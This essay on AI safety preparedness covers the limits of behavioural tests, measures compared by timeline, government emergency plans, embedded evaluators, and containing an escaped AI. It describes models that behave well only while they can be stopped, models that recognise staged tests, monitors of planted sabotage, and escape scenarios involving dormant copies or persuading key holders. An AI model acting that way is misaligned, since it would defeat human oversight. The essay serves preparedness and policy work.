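The work that lasted is mostly procedures that researchers can repeat on the next model. Detailed facts about one model go out of date much faster. A catalogue of 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet is little help to someone investigating Mythos 5.2, but the people who made it learned skills they can reuse.

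Even experts find it hard to predict which research will last. For people who expect AGI to be very different from current models, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* recommends studying topics that have stayed relevant for years and across model designs. Its example is superposition, which Cammarata now thinks networks mostly don't use.

### Why tests on present models can't settle the question

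In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent, because good behaviour in current models doesn't guarantee it in later ones.

Imagine two models. The first always pursues its developers' aims. The second does so only as long as people could stop it from doing anything else. By Bayes' rule, a set of test results changes the odds between them like this:

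new odds = old odds × (chance of the results from the first model ÷ chance of the results from the second)

If people can still stop both models, both behave well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many such tests the models pass. A researcher could try to convince the second model that nobody can stop it, but a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be good at recognising a staged opportunity.

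Interpretability matters so much here because the two models do differ on the inside, and a reliable scan might tell them apart. But the result would apply only to the model scanned. Developers would train the next one differently, perhaps with a new design, and would have to show that the scan still worked. If that model were superintelligent, they might have no other way to check the scan's answer.

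Testing can miss very rare failures even when a model is honest. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*. If an AI makes a million important decisions a day, its developer would need more than a billion representative tests without a failure to be fairly confident of less than one disastrous decision a year. For decisions that no AI has ever faced, nobody can say what a representative test would be.

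Tests on today's models can still show that a method doesn't work, as they did with training on near-copies. They can also justify relying on a method for one more generation if that generation isn't very different from the last. Researchers could learn more by testing some of the same methods, unchanged, on every new model and writing down a prediction beforehand. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage in one generation, 90% in the next and 75% in the one after that. Its users could see the decline and replace the monitor while it still caught most of the sabotage. A sudden jump in capabilities could make the same monitor fail without warning.

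## Which preparations keep their value

A monitor that catches less sabotage in each new generation of models may be a good investment if AGI is two years away and a poor one if it is 20 years away. A planner can compare it with something as different as a law or a university course by asking how long each takes to help, whether it needs a company or government to cooperate, whether it helps both if alignment proves hard and if it proves easy, and whether it will still help if AGI comes late.

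The main source of danger depends on how hard alignment is. If ordinary training is enough to align even very capable models, the main threats are people who steal or misuse them. If alignment is hard, even a careful company could build a model it can't control, and measures that restrain models or gain time become more valuable.

### Ten measures compared

These are rough judgments:

| Measure | How long before it helps | Whose cooperation it needs | If alignment is hard | If AGI comes late |
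|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Months for basic measures, years for the top level, which needs suitable buildings and chips | The company's, and the government's against foreign spies | Helps either way, since a thief could misuse an aligned model or lose control of a misaligned one | Still helps, though attackers improve too |
| Monitoring | Weeks or months, because developers can add it to existing models | The company's, because outsiders can't see its internal agents | Helps less, because a very capable model may hide its plans | The staff's skills outlast the tools |
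| Evaluations | Weeks or months, and half a set is already useful | Nobody's for released models, the company's for internal ones | Can expose failures, but a model that recognises tests may pass them | Tests expire, but skill in designing them lasts |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Months, because the first teams have started | The company's, unless a law compels it | Helps if somebody acts on bad findings | Helps more as standards and experience build up |
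| Government emergency plans | Months to write and rehearse, longer if officials need new powers | The government's, and companies' for information | Helps as long as people can still contain the AI | Helps if officials keep rehearsing |
| US-China incident hotline | Months, because it needs no treaty | Two rival governments' | Helps either way, because misuse can also cause a crisis | Helps if both sides keep it working |
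| Legislation | Often years, including the time to set up an agency | Legislators', then companies' | Helps more, because companies have more reason to avoid costly safeguards | Lasts, but rules written for today's models may not fit later ones |
| Preparation for a slowdown | Months for records of computing power, years for a treaty | Companies', and China's for a long delay | Helps most here, because research needs the extra time | Helps, but limits on computing power weaken as methods improve |
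| Foundational theory | Many years, because each step depends on earlier ones | Nobody's for the research, a company's to use it | Helps most here, because ordinary training may fail | Among the best choices, because researchers might finish it |
| Recruitment of students | Three to five years of study | Nobody's, beyond the students' own | Helps either way, because people can change topics | Among the best choices, because a field's growth compounds |

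No measure does well on all four criteria. Weight security comes fairly close, but its highest level takes years to reach. The two measures that need almost nobody's permission, theory and recruitment, are among the slowest. Most of the quick ones need a company's cooperation, so one company could undo several at once by withdrawing it. An outsider who expects AGI within two years can still test released models, or draft plans and laws for others to adopt.

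### What can't wait for better AI

One objection to much of this work is that superintelligence will make it unnecessary. A badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, accepts this reasoning for some problems, such as drug discovery, which AI may soon speed up so much that searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value.

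But some dangers will come before the AI that could help with them. A small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

Other problems have solutions that are available only for a while. The US and China could agree now that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might sign because it would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it would no longer have that reason to share, and it would have less reason to keep an earlier promise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that making such promises credible is very challenging.

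Human institutions are slow, which is a simpler reason to start early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years. Whoever is in charge when AI takes off will have to rely partly on what they already know. In 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the US and Britain couldn't easily use the best public models. Changing the purchasing rules and training staff beforehand would let AI help them sooner.

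The same work illustrates how little time leaders might have. If the past century's technological and political changes had all happened in a decade, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers might help a leader, but they couldn't make the leader think ten times faster.

Much of this preparation costs little if nobody ever needs it. A government can commit to act only if a specified warning sign appears, such as AI doing half of machine-learning researchers' work. Until then, it pays mainly to design and run tests for that sign. However, Anthropic's weakening of its promise to pause suggests that an easily made conditional promise may not survive once keeping it becomes difficult.

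*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that faster progress on algorithms now could leave less room for a sudden jump later, and so spread the change over a longer period. This conflicts with the case for buying time, because AGI would also arrive sooner, before the slowest measures in the table were ready. Anyone who considers those measures essential should therefore reject the proposal.

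### Government plans for an AI emergency

Officials can write and rehearse an emergency plan without waiting for new science. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for such plans in the US. It draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, in which officials prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take. It works through three scenarios: a company loses control of an AI, a foreign state steals a model's weights, and someone bypasses a freely downloadable model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

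In the first scenario, a company's AI already makes its research two or three times as fast, and its next model raises that to about ten times. That model can almost deceive the scientists who oversee it. It also suggests improvements to its own security that they can't reliably check. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. Worried employees don't know whom in government to call. Within days or months the AI is far more capable than any human scientist, and earlier versions of it have designed most of its safeguards.

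METR estimates that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast in October 2026, not far below the scenario's starting point. Wasil and colleagues think the best time to intervene is before the rapid acceleration, so a plan depends heavily on early warning.

### Detecting a dangerous system

Researchers at AI companies are often the first to notice a new ability. Wasil and colleagues therefore wanted officials to interview researchers at the top three to five companies regularly, perhaps monthly. They also proposed a whistleblower hotline, staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. Officials could combine what they heard with test results, companies' formal reports and signs that somebody was buying AI hardware unusually fast.

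California and New York have since begun requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and evaluations of their models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes a stricter federal law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the proposal would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell an agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. Fifteen days may be reasonable for investigating a past incident, but it is far too long if an AI is spreading, which would need to be reported within hours.

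### Outside evaluators inside companies

Wasil and colleagues also wanted auditors to work inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Companies have begun to do something similar voluntarily. Amodei made "embedded evaluators" the first step of the plan he published in September, and companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

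Embedded evaluators have roughly the same access as an employee. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to use it and question staff directly, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and look for problems it has missed.

METR was one of the first organisations to get this access. By October, six of its employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and others.

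METR's recent reviews show what better access adds. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had the right to block publication but didn't use it, and it removed nothing from the review. For its November assessment of automated research, METR had extensive internal data. Although Anthropic made heavy redactions, METR could share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material.

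METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment and independence.

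Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and a firm with that much at stake has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. Anthropic's proposed law would address part of the problem by creating a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a company couldn't simply pick the most lenient one.

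When the Accenture partnership began in September, nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators can publicly confirm or refute. For example, a company might claim that its monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage. An evaluator with an employee's access could test this by planting sabotage and measuring how much the monitor catches.

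### Deciding who may act

An evaluator who finds something alarming usually can't stop the company. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the government steps in within 48 hours to halt further development of the dangerous model, secure the weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. To move that fast, officials must already know which agency is in charge. Wasil and colleagues recommended a special emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills to test the plans.

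A trigger is useful only if people can tell when its conditions have been met. Even with extensive access, METR could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold, so a plan that waits for certainty may start too late. A plan could instead let a named official order a short halt on plausible evidence, and require a stronger case to extend it. Officials might be willing to order a halt of a few days because it harms a company much less than a mistaken ban.

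The US government can already intervene to some extent, as its June order to Anthropic showed. The power to block models, which Anthropic wants Congress to grant, would go further, but it would also require competent people to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem with OpenAI's policy blueprint, which includes a stronger federal centre for testing frontier models. Many of the duties in the blueprint depend on steps that it doesn't spell out. For instance, officials can't compare companies' safety reports until the companies measure the same things. Developing common tests and training people to judge the results is useful now, even if Congress takes years to pass a law.

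### Containing an AI that has escaped

Most safety research is about preventing a loss of control, and very little covers what to do after one. Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is an exception. It predicts that the need for response plans will grow as governments and companies use more capable AI in high-stakes work, such as defence.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a more detailed response scheme. It covers incidents in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. If they can't regain control, a response plan is useless, and only earlier preparation could have helped. Otherwise, the right response depends on whether the AI is deliberately resisting.

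Some incidents would be accidents, in which no AI agent was trying to escape human control. For example, large numbers of agents might compete for electricity or money so quickly that they exhausted the supply before people could intervene. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops installed in advance, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Once the agents stop interacting, the problem ends and people can restart the system. Governments and companies could install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty.

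An AI that resists would adapt to a fixed set of stops. Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly drastic steps against it:

| Severity | Response to an AI that resists | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Watch it more closely, isolate it and use other AI against it | Automatic off-switches and points where a person must approve the next step |
| Middle | Shut down networks and deny it computing power, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and national limits on networks and computing |
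| Highest | Shut down power and factories, and accept catastrophic harm to prevent extinction | Shutdowns across several countries, which also cut the links between their infrastructure |

Containing the AI isn't enough, because it may have left dormant copies on other devices. If responders restore the networks before removing those copies, the crisis could begin again.

The most drastic steps to stop an out-of-control AI could be nearly as dangerous as the AI. A long power cut would disrupt food supplies and stop medical equipment that keeps people alive, so a government might hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends more backup power and more robust supplies of food and medicine. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected people to survive it. These precautions would also help in an earthquake or a war, so they keep much of their value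 even if AGI comes late or never gets out of control.

Gruetzemacher also hopes to make some otherwise uncontainable incidents containable, though still very damaging. Engineers could build power-system off-switches that only a person can physically operate, or robots whose hardware needs a cryptographic key before it will act. A superintelligent system couldn't get past such barriers by reasoning alone, but it might persuade the person who holds the key. It might also be deterred if a takeover looked too uncertain, though this assumes it would weigh the risks as Gruetzemacher expects.

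The scheme leaves out how people would detect the incident and confirm what was happening. That is a large gap, since an AI could act faster than officials can decide. One government also cannot easily contain an AI that has copied itself to other countries.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

If an AI escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks, China could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick call from Washington might prevent retaliation and help both countries find and shut down copies of the AI.

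On September 20, 2026, the US proposed a channel for such warnings, through which it and China would tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a means of communication, nothing like a treaty, and that the US kept chip export controls out of the talks. Later that week, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up the channel and a dialogue on superintelligence, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

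Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the channel was still in development and that the governments also planned to exchange their best methods for testing models.

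China has an emergency framework that it could use on its side. Its emergency law divides a response into preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Xi called in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. That year, an update to a Chinese AI safety framework made preventing loss of control a principle.

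A hotline can't make either government admit an embarrassing failure, and neither government can report an incident that its own companies have hidden. It therefore works best alongside domestic reporting and evaluators inside companies. The governments could also practise by using it for minor incidents, so that the officials already know each other when a dangerous one happens.

### Dividing a small team's year

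A team that can't do everything can look for work that is worth doing on any plausible forecast. Suppose a team has three four-month blocks, and AGI will arrive in either 2 or 12 years. The team can use each block to help a government write and rehearse an emergency plan, build evaluations for current models, or set up a course for students. The points below are invented. They show how much good a block does under each timeline, so they already include leverage. Each further block spent on the same measure adds less.

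| Measure | AGI in 2 years: first, second and third block | AGI in 12 years: first, second and third block |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 10, 4, 1 | 8, 3, 1 |
| Evaluations | 9, 7, 5 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Course for students | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

The plan's first block is valuable on both timelines because the government has no plan to begin with, and a basic one helps whenever the emergency comes. The evaluations are mostly obsolete in 12 years, and the course produces no researchers within two. Here are some of the ways to divide the year:

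| Months on plan, evaluations and course | Total if AGI comes in 2 years | Total if AGI comes in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0 | 15 | 12 |
| 0, 12, 0 | 21 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 4, 8, 0 | 26 | 11 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 19 | 19 |
| 4, 0, 8 | 10 | 24 |

The team should spend four months on the emergency plan, and never eight, whatever it believes about timelines. If it puts the chance of early AGI below about 36%, it should spend the remaining eight months on the course. Above about 53%, it should spend them on evaluations, and between those figures it should split them equally between the two. A team that doesn't trust any forecast might also choose the equal split, since it is never more than 7 points worse than the best choice. Spending all eight months on evaluations could be 13 points worse, and spending them all on the course could be 16 points worse.

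The emergency plan is a safe choice only if officials will use it. If they will, and the two timelines are equally likely, the first four months of work on the plan are worth 9 points on average. The best alternative use of that time is a second block of evaluations, worth 4 points. The team should drop the plan if it thinks officials are less than about 44% likely to use it, and it can ask them before it starts writing.
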